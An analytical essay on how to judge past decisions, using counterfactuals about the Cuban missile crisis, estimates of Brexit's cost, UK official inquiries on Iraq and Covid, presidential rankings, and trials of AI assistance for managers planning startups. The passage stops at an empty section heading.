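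Cotenability is harder to establish. Khrushchev backed down during the blockade after days of negotiation, in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. A surprise attack that killed Soviet soldiers would have made such a deal much harder to reach, so it is not safe to assume that he would also have backed down after a strike.

The causal chain needs a probability for each link. Suppose a strike had a 60% chance of leading to an American invasion, Soviet troops had a 30% chance of using a nuclear weapon against the invaders, and the United States had a 70% chance of replying in kind. The probability of nuclear war by this route is

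0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 ≈ 13%

If each estimate could be wrong by 15 percentage points, the answer could be anywhere from 4% to 29%. It is hard to narrow that range much using history, because no nuclear power has bombed another's nuclear missiles. Researchers have to base theories of escalation on milder cases, such as border clashes.

The blockade carried some of the same risk, since Kennedy might have ordered a strike if Khrushchev had refused to move the missiles. If there was a one-in-three chance of a later strike, and it would have been as dangerous as an immediate one, the blockade had about a 4% risk of leading to nuclear war that way. Choosing the blockade would therefore have lowered the risk by about eight percentage points, not 13. By the same numbers, a strike would most likely not have led to nuclear war, and an analyst using Harvey's method would not overlook that possibility.

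### Tracing how a decision came about

Levy recommends combining counterfactuals with process tracing, which means searching the record for evidence of each step between a supposed cause and its result. This can help to show whether advice changed a decision. For example, Kennedy's generals told him that bombing would probably miss some of the missiles, and process tracing could help to show whether their warnings turned him against a strike.

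In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four kinds of evidence by how much an analyst learns from finding or not finding it. The following table gives made-up probabilities for each kind, for an analyst who is initially 50% confident in a hypothesis.

| Kind of evidence | Chance of finding it if the warnings changed Kennedy's mind | Chance of finding it if they didn't | Probability that they did, if the analyst finds it | Probability that they did, if the analyst doesn't |
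|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |

A hypothesis fails a hoop test if something it requires did not happen. If a warning changed Kennedy's mind, he must have heard it before he decided. General Walter Sweeney told him on 21 October that a strike was not certain to destroy every missile, but Kennedy had already decided on a blockade the day before, so Sweeney's briefing can't have changed his mind. The broader hypothesis that a warning of this kind did so survives, because Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had given a similar one on 16 October. A recording in which Kennedy gave the warnings as his reason would be a smoking gun for that hypothesis. Failing to find one would be only weak evidence against it, since leaders often don't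 explain their decisions.

Process tracing works only on events that took place. An analyst can trace how Kennedy reached his decision but has to rely on theory to judge how Soviet troops would have reacted to a strike. Records can still show what people intended to do. Moscow forbade its commander in Cuba to use nuclear weapons without permission, which is a reason to lower the 30% in the second link of the chain, although nobody knows whether he would have obeyed during an invasion.

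Historians disagree about which alternatives deserve this treatment. Niall Ferguson accepts only those that people at the time considered and recorded, and sees no workable alternative to this rule. Levy would also accept interviews as evidence, and would include some options that the leaders never considered. Ferguson's rule guards against fantasy, but under it we couldn't ask what an adviser could have contributed by suggesting something new.

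### Which counterfactuals experts believe

Experts can follow these rules and still favour the counterfactuals that suit them. In experiments published in 2001, Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow asked specialists how easily well-known events could have turned out differently. They tended to resist counterfactuals that threatened their own theories. Someone who believes that nuclear deterrence reliably keeps the peace, for example, has a reason to deny that the missile crisis nearly ended in war.

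Tetlock and Lebow also asked the specialists for the probabilities of peaceful and violent endings to the missile crisis. The specialists judged violence more likely when asked about specific violent endings, and their probabilities for all the endings added up to more than 100%. For example, an expert might give peace 70% and violence 30%, but then give 20% to a limited strike, 15% to an invasion, 10% to fighting that spreads to Berlin and 5% to nuclear war. The violent endings now add up to 50%, which brings the total with peace to 120%.

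Dividing every figure by 1.2 brings the total back to 100%, but it also cuts the chance of peace from 70% to 58%, and the answers don't show which figure was right. An evaluator could therefore make a rejected option look reckless by listing more ways for it to fail. But imagining other outcomes helps to reduce hindsight bias, as Levy notes. It is safest to describe the good and bad outcomes of every option in equal detail and require the probabilities to add up to 100%.

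Language models can write dozens of such scenarios, which makes this error easy to produce. An evaluator can check whether a model's answers about bombing Cuba are consistent, even though nobody can check them against the truth. One test is to ask for the probability of violence as a whole in one session and of each kind of violence in other sessions, then compare the sum of the separate probabilities with the first answer.

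### Building a country that never existed

Economists can rely less on imagination when a decision affects something that many countries measure in the same way. The British vote to leave the European Union in June 2016 is a good case, since betting markets had given Leave only about a 30% chance and few of the effects would have come before the vote. The usual method is synthetic control, which uses a weighted mix of other countries to stand in for a United Kingdom that voted to remain:

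synthetic UK = w₁ × country 1 + w₂ × country 2 + ...

The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. Researchers choose them so that the mix follows the real UK as closely as possible before the vote, and then keep them fixed. The gap between the real UK and the mix after the vote is the estimated effect of Brexit.

Different mixes of countries can match the past equally well but give different answers. Suppose Britain grew by 2% a year before the vote and 1% a year afterwards. Country A grew by 3% throughout, country B slowed from 1% to 0.5%, and country C slowed from 2% to 1.2%. Before the vote, Britain's growth matched that of C and that of an equal mix of A and B. Nine years after the vote, Britain is about 7% poorer than the mix but about 2% poorer than C.

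Real estimates of the cost of Brexit have the same problem. Three analyses used synthetic control, but they gave the United States very different weights in their mixes of countries. *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (Bloom, Bunn and colleagues, 2025) compared Britain with 33 other countries. *The Economic Impact of Brexit, Nine Years On* (Springford, 2025) reports Springford's earlier estimate, and The Sunday Times' *Would UK be better off without Brexit?* (2025) describes the countries in his mix. *From DiD to SDID* (Mendez) reanalysed data from a well-known study of 24 economies.

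| Estimate | Years matched | Weight of the United States | Estimated loss of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mendez | 1995–2016 | about 20% | 3.1% by the end of 2018 |
| Springford | 2009–2016 | 31% | 5% by mid-2022 |
| Bloom and colleagues | 2006–2016 | 61% | near the top of a range of 6% to 10% by early 2025 |

The estimated losses rise partly because the later estimates cover more years. They also depend heavily on the weight given to the United States, whose economy grew unusually fast after 2016. For every ten percentage points by which the United States outgrew the rest of the mix, raising its weight from 31% to 61% adds three percentage points to the estimated cost of Brexit.

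The economist Julian Jessop makes this objection in *What the NBER gets wrong on the ‘Economic Impact of Brexit’*. He argues that the United States was the outlier, thanks to cheap energy, a large fiscal stimulus and the AI boom. He considers France and Germany more obvious benchmarks, and on GDP per person Britain did slightly worse than France and slightly better than Germany. Springford agrees that comparing Britain with France and Germany, or with the G7 average, shows no effect, but he still concludes that the cost was large.

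France and Germany are flawed benchmarks too. Brexit probably hurt them, since they trade heavily with Britain, so comparing Britain with them would hide part of its loss. Besides the American-heavy mix, Bloom and colleagues tried four simpler ways of weighting the 33 countries. They found a loss with all five methods, with an average of 8%. The lowest figure, 6%, came from giving more weight to large economies near Britain.

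In *Measuring the Regional Economic Cost of Brexit*, Alabrese, Edenhofer and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid relying on the researcher's choice of comparison countries. They combined five sources, such as American states and European regions, in all 31 possible ways. For each combination, they pretended that Brexit had happened several years early and tested how well the resulting mix predicted British output up to 2015. They then gave the most weight to the combinations that predicted best. This is fairer than letting the researcher choose one combination, but it didn't settle the size of the loss. One version of the method put the shortfall at 3% to 5% with quarterly GDP and 7% to 8% with annual output.

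### Ruling out a false alarm

A gap could also appear by chance. One check is to apply the method to countries that didn't hold a referendum, as if they had. When Bloom and colleagues did this, Britain's GDP result was the lowest of the 34 countries, which would happen about 3% of the time if nothing unusual had happened to Britain. Mendez instead pretended that the vote had happened on twenty earlier dates. The false gaps were typically about 0.9% of GDP, less than a third of his estimate for 2018. Several more elaborate versions of his method gave losses between 2.7% and 3.1%, so the choice of formula mattered much less here than the choice of countries does in the later estimates.

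These checks can't rule out other shocks that hit countries differently after 2016, such as Covid. Springford eventually stopped updating his model, and the Centre for European Reform's *Welcome to Doppelgänger Britain* quotes him blaming the shock to energy prices. It also reports that the economist Jonathan Portes thinks the true loss is more likely to be 2% to 3%.

Comparing British companies with one another avoids some of these problems, because they all faced the same national economy. Bloom and colleagues found that companies with closer links to the EU before the vote did worse after it. These estimated losses were generally smaller than those from comparing countries, but they leave out harm to companies with no direct links to the EU. Combining both kinds of evidence, Bloom and colleagues estimated that Brexit had reduced GDP by 6% to 8%, and they kept that range in a later version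 with data to the end of 2025. The evidence for some loss is strong, but a careful evaluator would allow a wider range for its size.

### Counterfactuals too far from the data

Synthetic control fails visibly when no mix of other countries resembles the one that made the decision. If Britain had grown faster than every other country before 2016, no weighted average of the others could have matched its growth. Other statistical models produce an estimate however unusual the case is, which makes their failures harder to notice.

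Suppose researchers have data on peacekeeping missions with between 1,000 and 5,000 troops, and x is the number of troops in thousands. Two formulas for the percentage of missions that succeed are

- 30 + 5x
- 25 + 9x − 0.7x²

Within the data, the two formulas' predictions never differ by more than 2.5 percentage points, so a researcher could hardly use the records of past missions to choose between them. But for a mission with 10,000 troops, the first predicts success 80% of the time and the second 45%, so the prediction depends almost entirely on which formula the researcher chose.

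King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, proved that the further a counterfactual lies from the data, the more conclusions about it depend on the choice of model. They also developed tests researchers can use to detect this dependence. In *When Can History Be Our Guide*, they applied such tests to research on the effects of democracy and of UN peacebuilding. They found that many scholars had unknowingly drawn conclusions based more on their models than on their data, and that history doesn't contain enough information to answer some questions.

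King and Zeng argue in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* that researchers usually don't know the correct formula, which they could safely apply far from the data. The air strike on Cuba is an extreme counterfactual, far from the data on ordinary wars, so a model trained on those wars would give a precise-looking probability with almost no evidence behind it. An AI adviser's estimate deserves the same suspicion. A simple way to find out how far the adviser is extrapolating is to ask it for the most similar real cases and check how similar they are.

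### A better result or a better bet

Even a perfect reconstruction would show only whether another option would have turned out better, not whether it was the better choice given what the leader could have known at the time.

Kennedy didn't know that the Soviet forces in Cuba had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, which they could have used against an invasion. American officials learnt this only decades later. Without that information, an adviser in 1962 might have put the chance of Soviet troops using a nuclear weapon against invaders at 5% instead of 30%. The risk of nuclear war by this route would then have been

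0.6 × 0.05 × 0.7 ≈ 2%

instead of 13%. If a strike was worth a risk of up to 5%, it was a good bet on the evidence of 1962 and a bad one on the evidence available now. A historian who uses the later figure to praise Kennedy's judgment is giving him credit for knowledge he didn't have.

People in politics often confuse whether a decision was reasonable at the time with how it turned out. Hillary Clinton voted in the Senate to authorise the Iraq war, and Levy quotes her saying four years later that she wouldn't have done so knowing what people knew by then. That answer is about how the war turned out and leaves open whether the vote was reasonable when she cast it.

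The estimates of Brexit's cost have the same limit. According to Bloom and colleagues, economists around the time of the referendum predicted an average long-run loss of about 4% of GDP, which was close to the loss Bloom and colleagues estimate for 2021 but too low for 2025. Given that forecast, someone who thought leaving the EU was worth 5% of GDP could reasonably have voted to leave, even if the true cost turned out to be 7%. Voters also couldn't know which form of Brexit they would get. Alabrese and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the distant trading relationship the government chose, and a closer one would probably have cost less.

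An evaluator can estimate each option's prospects twice, first using only documents from before the decision and then using everything known now. If the two estimates differ greatly, the decider lacked important information, and the evaluator can then ask whether anyone could have obtained it in time. American intelligence never confirmed that the short-range warheads were in Cuba, but an adviser who warned Kennedy that they might be there would have improved his decision whether or not he bombed the sites.

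## Official inquiries and historians' verdicts

Official inquiries are a promising way to judge decision quality because their members can often read the papers a leader saw before deciding, decades earlier than historians can. But inquiries usually begin after something has gone wrong, and someone outside the inquiry decides which questions it will cover.

### How an inquiry works

In Britain, ministers choose who runs an inquiry and set its terms of reference, the list of matters it must examine. Some inquiries rely on the government's cooperation. Others have powers under the Inquiries Act 2005, which lets the chair demand documents and take evidence on oath, but not rule on civil or criminal liability. People criticised in a draft report normally get a chance to respond, which corrects mistakes but can add years to an inquiry.

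Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, chaired the committee of Privy Counsellors that produced the *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), usually called the Butler Review. Sir John Chilcot, another former senior official, chaired the Iraq Inquiry, which reported in 2016. Baroness Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry and published its findings on political decisions in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025).

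| | Butler Review | Iraq Inquiry | Covid-19 Inquiry, political decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up | February 2004 | June 2009 | June 2022 |
| Reported | July 2004 | July 2016 | November 2025 |
| Could compel evidence | No | No | Yes |
| Main question | How good was the intelligence on weapons, and how did the government use it? | Was the invasion right and necessary, and could Britain have prepared better? | How did the four UK governments make their main decisions? |

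An inquiry's power to compel evidence matters when a government resists. In 2023 the Cabinet Office lost a court case in which it tried to avoid giving the Covid-19 Inquiry complete copies of Boris Johnson's WhatsApp messages.

None of these inquiries had a fixed test for a good decision, so one chair may ask whether ministers acted reasonably and another whether they were right.

### Two verdicts on Iraq

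Britain joined the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, largely on the grounds that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons, but nobody found any stockpiles. Butler's committee had less than six months to find out why the intelligence had been wrong. According to *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* (Stinson, 2004), the committee's job included comparing prewar intelligence with postwar findings.

The Butler Review also compared secret assessments with what the government told the public. In March 2002 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, called the intelligence on Iraq's weapons "sporadic and patchy". In September the prime minister, Tony Blair, told Parliament it was "extensive, detailed and authoritative". More reports had arrived in between, but Butler's committee found that the government's published dossier put more weight on the intelligence than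 it could bear, though it found no deliberate distortion.

The Butler Review could not judge whether the Iraq war was a good decision. In *Statement by Lord Butler*, Butler acknowledged critics' complaints that the review's terms of reference left out the reasons for going to war.

The Iraq Inquiry concluded that Britain had joined the invasion of Iraq before exhausting the peaceful options (Chilcot, 2016, *Statement by Sir John Chilcot*). It found that Saddam posed no imminent threat and that the existing policy of containment could have continued for some time. It also found that the government had presented the threat with a "certainty that was not justified" and had planned inadequately for the aftermath (The Christian Science Monitor, *Iraq war plan 'wholly inadequate,' UK report finds after 7-year inquiry*).

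The two reports differ mainly because they answered different questions. Both examined the September dossier, and neither found that anyone had deliberately falsified the intelligence. Someone who read only the Butler Review could conclude that Blair made a reasonable decision on bad information. The Iraq Inquiry argued that an immediate invasion was unnecessary even if Iraq had the weapons the agencies described. That argument doesn't depend on anything learnt after the invasion, so it is a verdict on the quality of the decision and not only on the outcome.

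The Butler and Chilcot reports aren't independent of each other, because Chilcot sat on Butler's committee. To measure how reliable such verdicts are, a government would have to give two separate panels the same files and the same question.

Blair told the Iraq Inquiry that nobody could have known in advance how difficult the occupation would be. Chilcot answered, "We do not agree that hindsight is required." Officials had warned before the invasion of internal strife, Iranian interference and al-Qaeda activity. But planners also prepared for burning oil fields, a flood of refugees and chemical attacks, most of which never happened. A fair test of foresight would include every warning in the files, even the false alarms, and count how many came true.

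In the Tony Blair Institute's *Statement in Response to The Report of the Chilcot Iraq Inquiry* (2016), Blair accepted responsibility for the decision to invade Iraq "without exception or excuse". He still defended removing Saddam, arguing that Saddam would have threatened the region again and might have fought the uprisings of 2011 as brutally as Syria's government did. His case depends on what would have happened over eight years without the invasion, so it is more speculative than Chilcot's claim that containment could have continued for some time.

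### The 23,000 deaths

UK ministers introduced voluntary restrictions on 16 March 2020 and a compulsory lockdown on 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's main criticism was that the lockdown should have started a week earlier. According to its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, about 23,000 fewer people would then have died in England by 1 July.

The number comes from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021). Its model divides the population of each English health region into those who can catch the virus, those who have caught it but can't yet pass it on, those who are infectious, and those who have recovered. The virus spreads faster when more people are infectious and when people mix more.

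The researchers fitted the model to data on deaths, hospital patients, tests and antibodies. They let the rate of transmission change around the dates of the main policies, then moved those changes by a week and ran the epidemic again. The estimated deaths up to 1 July were:

- 25,600 with measures a week earlier (95% interval 15,900 to 38,400)
- 48,600 with the actual dates
- 132,800 with lockdown a week later (91,900 to 180,700).

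A week matters this much because epidemics grow exponentially at first. If infections double every five days, they multiply by about 2.6 (2^(7/5)) in a week.

The inquiry's figure of 23,000 deaths avoided is the difference between 48,600 and 25,600. Using the ends of the interval gives a range of about 10,000 to 33,000, which does not account for the possibility that the model itself is wrong. A second model, in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, gives a reduction of about 34,000 deaths by 1 June, which is above that range even though it covers a shorter period.

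In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation objected to a sentence in the inquiry's executive summary, which said modelling had "established" that an earlier lockdown would have cut deaths by 48%. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the regulator said the wording overstated the certainty of the estimate, and that the estimate was not for an earlier lockdown alone. Neil Ferguson, whose team built the model, confirmed that it had moved both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier.

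The second criticism is more serious. The inquiry was judging a government that could have locked down on 16 March, but the model also assumes voluntary measures from about 9 March. Under the model, bringing only the lockdown forward would probably have saved fewer lives, because the virus would have spread faster in the week before it.

The inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, replied in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definitive. He pointed out that the main report said "estimated" and "could have", and promised better checks on future summaries. He said the published paper had not made the point about voluntary measures clear, and that Ferguson's confirmation did not change the position. He added that Hallett's conclusion rested on all the evidence, including a consensus that lockdown should have come a week earlier.

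That is a fair defence of the conclusion, but it doesn't justify the figure of 23,000 deaths. Without a new run of the model that changes only the date of the lockdown, nobody knows how many of those deaths an earlier lockdown alone would have prevented.

Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports stronger objections from Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson. They argued that the inquiry had treated a "what if" scenario as historical fact, and that nobody could test the model's assumptions. They also complained that the modelling was not a peer-reviewed study in a scientific journal, but Knock and colleagues had published their modelling in *Science Translational Medicine*.

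Their strongest point is that the model assumes earlier advice would simply have made people change their behaviour earlier. Many people had already cut back on travel and social contact before 23 March. If they did so because rising deaths frightened them, and not because of government advice, the same advice a week earlier, when fewer people had died, might have changed their behaviour less.

UnHerd (2025) called the inquiry's figure not credible, citing a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by only about 3% on average. That average covers many countries, whose lockdowns differed in strictness and began at different stages of the epidemic, so it doesn't show how many deaths England would have avoided by locking down a week earlier in March 2020. But it is a reason to doubt how much of the fall in transmission the lockdown itself caused.

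A count of deaths avoided is also only a partial measure of the decision. Knock and colleagues warned that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn restrictions also came sooner. The count leaves out the harm lockdowns did to schooling, work and other medical care, and people disagree about how to weigh that harm against deaths from Covid.

The inquiry also makes a better argument, which does not depend on a model. It says that by 13 March it was clear that there were several times as many cases as previously estimated, and that only slowing the spread risked overwhelming hospitals. A lockdown on 16 March would have come three days later. Here the inquiry judges ministers by what they could have known, and anyone can check its argument against the papers from that week.

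Collateral Global's *Analysis of UK Covid Inquiry* objects that the legal format concentrates on who did or said what instead of on the scientific evidence about restrictions. Lawyers questioning witnesses are well placed to establish whether a minister received a warning on 13 March, but they have to rely on experts to estimate what would have happened if the minister had acted on it. The UK inquiry relied on an expert whose own team had advised the government at the time.

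The inquiry could also compare four governments that faced the same virus. In autumn 2020 Scotland quickly introduced strict local measures, and the inquiry credits them with slowing the growth in cases and avoiding a nationwide lockdown that season. England imposed weaker restrictions and ended up in a second national lockdown. The comparison is useful evidence, but four governments are a very small sample, and Scotland and England differ in more than their policies.

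### Why inquiries can't give an error rate

Governments set up inquiries after disasters. Suppose a country's leaders make 1,000 major decisions, 36 of them end in disaster, and an inquiry follows each disaster. The inquiries correctly find that 20 of the 36 decisions were reckless and 16 were sound. Two very different countries could produce these same findings, because the inquiries don't examine the other 964 decisions.

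| | Reckless decisions | Disasters among them | Sound decisions | Disasters among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 200 | 20 (10%) | 800 | 16 (2%) |
| Country B | 500 | 20 (4%) | 500 | 16 (3.2%) |

Leaders are reckless 20% of the time in country A and 50% of the time in country B, but inquiries find recklessness in 56% of the cases they examine in both. Improving the inquiries themselves would not reveal the difference, because it lies in the 964 decisions that nobody reviewed. In country A, 180 of the 200 reckless decisions go unnoticed.

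The same gap makes it hard to learn which habits cause disasters. Butler's committee worried about the "informality and circumscribed character" of decision-making under Blair, who often settled matters with a few advisers instead of the full cabinet. If inquiries found this habit in 30 of 36 disasters, that would be evidence against it only if leaders decided this way in less than 83% of their other decisions.

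Inquiries sometimes look at successes and lucky escapes. The Butler Review also covered Libya and the nuclear smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, where British intelligence had done well. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry judged that all four UK governments took a risk in late 2021, and that the consequences would have been disastrous if the vaccines had been less effective or the Omicron variant had been as severe as earlier ones. But both inquiries were set up only because something else had gone badly wrong.

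Aviation has a better system. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident there. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the other airline. In 1976 NASA began collecting confidential reports of such near misses, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. International rules also require investigators to examine serious incidents in which nobody was hurt, and to look for causes instead of blame.

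Voluntary reports can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many near misses go unreported. Airlines address this with recorders that store data from routine flights, so they can count how often crews approach a runway too fast, even when they land safely.

A government could get some of the same benefit by reviewing a random sample of its major decisions every year, whatever their results. If reviewers found 4 reckless decisions in a sample of 20, the true share would probably lie between 6% and 44%. Even that wide a range would suggest that the country was more like A than B. Leaders would have to tolerate reviews of decisions that nobody had complained about, which may be why few governments do this.

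### How historians change their minds

Historians can judge leaders who never faced an inquiry, and they can wait until the consequences are clearer. Surveys of how they rank American presidents show how much waiting changes the verdict. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Sr. polled 75 experts in 1962. Since 2000, the television network C-SPAN has asked historians to score presidents from 1 to 10 on ten equally weighted qualities, such as crisis leadership and the pursuit of equal justice.

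| President | Schlesinger, 1962 (31 presidents) | C-SPAN, 2000 (41 presidents) | C-SPAN, 2021 (44 presidents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Truman | 9th | 5th | 6th |
| Dwight Eisenhower | 21st (tied) | 9th | 5th |
| Ulysses Grant | 30th | 33rd | 20th |

Eisenhower's improved reputation owes a lot to newly opened archives. Many contemporaries thought he played golf while his subordinates ran the country. His private papers became available in the 1970s, and the political scientist Fred Greenstein used them to argue in 1982 that Eisenhower had deliberately hidden how closely he controlled policy. The papers are a good reason to revise the verdict on him because they show how he made decisions.

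Later events probably helped Eisenhower's reputation. He ended the fighting in Korea and avoided another large war, which looked more impressive after Vietnam. His successors' actions did not make his decisions in the 1950s any better, although their failures may have shown that avoiding war was harder than it had seemed.

The outcome of the Cold War can explain little of Truman's high standing among historians, who already ranked him ninth among presidents in 1962, almost thirty years before the Soviet Union collapsed. He is the usual example of a president whom later events vindicated, because the collapse followed four decades of the containment policy he had begun. The change of opinion about him was mainly among the public, whose approval of him had fallen to 22% in 1952, during the Korean War.

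Grant's reputation rose mainly because historians' values changed. In the early twentieth century, many historians thought it had been a mistake to protect the rights of freed slaves after the Civil War, and they remembered Grant for the corruption in his administration. After the civil rights movement, historians gave him more credit for using federal troops and courts against the Ku Klux Klan. He had done this in public, so they didn't need newly opened archives to learn about it. New editions of his papers and new biographies also helped, and the three causes can't be separated precisely for any president.

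C-SPAN's separate scores offer a rough way to tell whether a president's reputation rose because of changed values or new evidence. If he gains mostly on equal justice, changed values probably explain it, while a gain on administrative skill suggests new evidence about how he worked. However, a president's overall reputation can influence every score, and where many presidents have similar totals, a small change in score can shift a president's rank by several places.

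A more basic limitation for someone evaluating an adviser is that the rankings rate whole presidencies, which combine hundreds of decisions, many advisers and a great deal of luck. A historian who studies one decision can assess an adviser better, but needs the kind of documents that inquiries collect.

### Records a future inquiry would need

A good inquiry provides a documented account of what leaders knew, what they asked and what their advisers told them, which no other method does. openDemocracy's *The Butler report* calls the Butler review one of the most informative views of intelligence gathering ever made public. The Iraq Inquiry published Blair's private notes to President Bush, including one from July 2002 that began, "I will be with you, whatever." Evaluators who reject an inquiry's conclusions can still use its documents to judge the decision.

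This depends on the documents surviving. The Covid-19 Inquiry could compel evidence, but it couldn't recover WhatsApp messages that ministers and officials had deleted or lost with old phones. Conversations with AI systems could disappear just as easily, especially if leaders use personal accounts.

Some existing law covers officials' conversations with AI. In 2025 New Scientist used Britain's freedom of information law to obtain ChatGPT conversations that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had held in his official role. He had asked, among other things, why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. Such a request works only if someone has kept the conversation. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use "high-risk" AI systems to keep their automatic logs for at least six months, but it exempts military and national security uses. Six months would also be too short for most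 inquiries. Butler's committee started work almost eleven months after the invasion of Iraq, and Chilcot's more than six years after. The Covid-19 Inquiry published its seventh report, on testing and tracing, in November 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026).

A transcript alone would not be enough. To reconstruct what an AI system contributed, an inquiry would need:

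- the exact version of the system, with its settings and any hidden instructions
- every question the leader or staff asked, and every document they supplied
- every answer in full, including the ones they discarded
- any web pages or files the system consulted, as they were at the time
- a dated note of who read the advice and what they had intended to do before reading it.

The discarded answers matter because a system can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose it recommends a raid in 30% of runs. An official who favours the raid and asks five times has a 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83% chance of getting at least one answer that supports it. An inquiry that saw only that answer would conclude that the system recommended the raid, when it usually advised against it.

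If the developer also preserved the AI system itself, an inquiry could test its advice without hindsight, which is impossible with human advisers. Butler and Chilcot had to question people who knew how the war had gone. A preserved system would have no information about the result if its training ended before the decision and it had no access to later information. Investigators could give it the original file again, then remove one doubtful intelligence report and see whether its advice changed. Companies regularly retire old models, so a government would have to arrange for preservation when it starts using the system.

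Complete records could also make leaders more cautious about what they ask. A president who expects every question to be published may avoid admitting ignorance, or may switch to a private account that leaves no official record. Sealing the records for a fixed period, and letting only an inquiry open them sooner, would reduce that risk while keeping the evidence.

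## Trials that gave strategists AI help

An inquiry with complete records could show what advice an AI system gave a leader, but not what the leader would have decided without it. Randomised trials can estimate how AI help changes decisions on average, but researchers still have to decide what counts as better judgment. In the trials closest to strategic decisions, researchers have measured it by expert ratings, by whether participants chose correctly between two startups, and by a business's revenue and profit.

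Earlier research tested AI on its own. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim found in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) that language models could generate and evaluate startup strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. But a manager who gets a good strategy from AI may ignore it, misunderstand it or choose a worse one, so researchers also need to test people who have AI help.

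### Managers planning a startup

The largest of these trials is *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), in which Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues analysed the plans of 976 managers whom they had recruited online in December 2024. The managers had to plan a profitable technology startup that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. Each wrote at least 250 words on how the startup would create value and estimated its chance of success. They then revised their plans under one of three conditions:

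- 328 managers worked alone.
- 322 could chat with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI.
- 326 could chat with Aristotle, a system that the researchers had built from three GPT-4o assistants. One assistant passed each question to one of the other two, which either proposed a theory of how the business would create value or gave guidance on it.

Both chat windows were named Aristotle so that managers would expect the same from each. Two experts rated the plans from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used AI. Two newer language models each rated every plan ten times. The experts and the models also estimated each plan's chance of success. The table shows how much more each measure rose with AI help than without it, and an asterisk marks differences significant at the 5% level.

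| Yardstick | GPT-4o | Aristotle |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' rating of quality (1 to 5) | +0.26* | −0.03 |
| Models' rating of quality (1 to 5) | +0.10* | +0.04 |
| Experts' estimate of the chance of success | +6.2 points* | −0.9 points |
| Models' estimate of the chance of success | +0.3 points | +0.5 points* |
| Managers' own estimate of the chance of success | +1.7 points | +3.3 points* |

GPT-4o raised the experts' ratings by about a fifth of a standard deviation, while Aristotle did not raise them. Better prose alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because Aristotle ran on the same model. Aristotle helped more by the managers' own estimates, but that difference could be due to chance.

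Higher confidence is reasonable if the plan has improved, and comparing the managers' estimates with the experts' is one way to check. Managers were more optimistic than the experts in all three groups. The gap narrowed from 27 points to 23 with GPT-4o, widened from 24 to 29 with Aristotle, and stayed at about 28 for managers working alone.

This check assumes that the experts were right, which can't be tested because nobody built the startups. Before any help, the managers gave their own plans an average 63% chance of success, while the experts gave them 37% and the models 19%. The appendix lists one expert for each version of a plan, so each expert rating apparently came from one person, and single reviewers are often unreliable. When the researchers sorted the plans into three bands of quality, experts and models agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance (kappa of 0.23).

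### Experience, education and confidence

Camuffo and colleagues conclude that Aristotle improved experienced managers' plans without inflating their confidence, but made highly educated managers more confident without improving their plans. The effects on each group, again compared with working alone, were as follows:

| Yardstick | 184 managers with at least ten years of managerial experience | 113 managers with PhDs |
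|---|---|---|
| Experts' rating of quality (1 to 5) | +0.42* | +0.16 |
| Own estimate of the chance of success | +4.0 points | +8.4 points* |
| Confidence in their theory (1 to 7) | +0.39* | −0.06 |

Whether confidence rose depends on the measure. The managers with PhDs raised their estimates of success, but their stated confidence in their theories hardly changed. The experienced managers' stated confidence rose significantly (p = 0.012), which contradicts the paper's abstract. Both groups' answers to another confidence question, in the appendix, fell slightly, and the researchers may have had that question in mind when they wrote the abstract.

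The trial also doesn't show that experienced managers benefit more than managers with PhDs. The improvement in experienced managers' plans was only just significant (p = 0.046), and the researchers made many such comparisons. The two groups' gains in quality differ by 0.26 points, with a standard error of about 0.32, so chance could easily explain the difference.

When managers with PhDs used GPT-4o, the experts' estimates of their chance of success rose by 16 points more than for those working alone, so education was not a general obstacle to using AI well. Among managers with PhDs, 64% of those using Aristotle asked only one question, compared with 34% of those using GPT-4o. The Aristotle users may have handed over the task and accepted the first answer, but the groups were small, with 36 people using each system.

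The researchers deliberately made it hard for Aristotle to show an advantage by choosing a fairly simple problem and using only three of the ten assistants they had designed. GPT-4o is also far behind current models, so the results are better evidence about how to measure AI help than about how much current models would help.

### Picking the more successful startup

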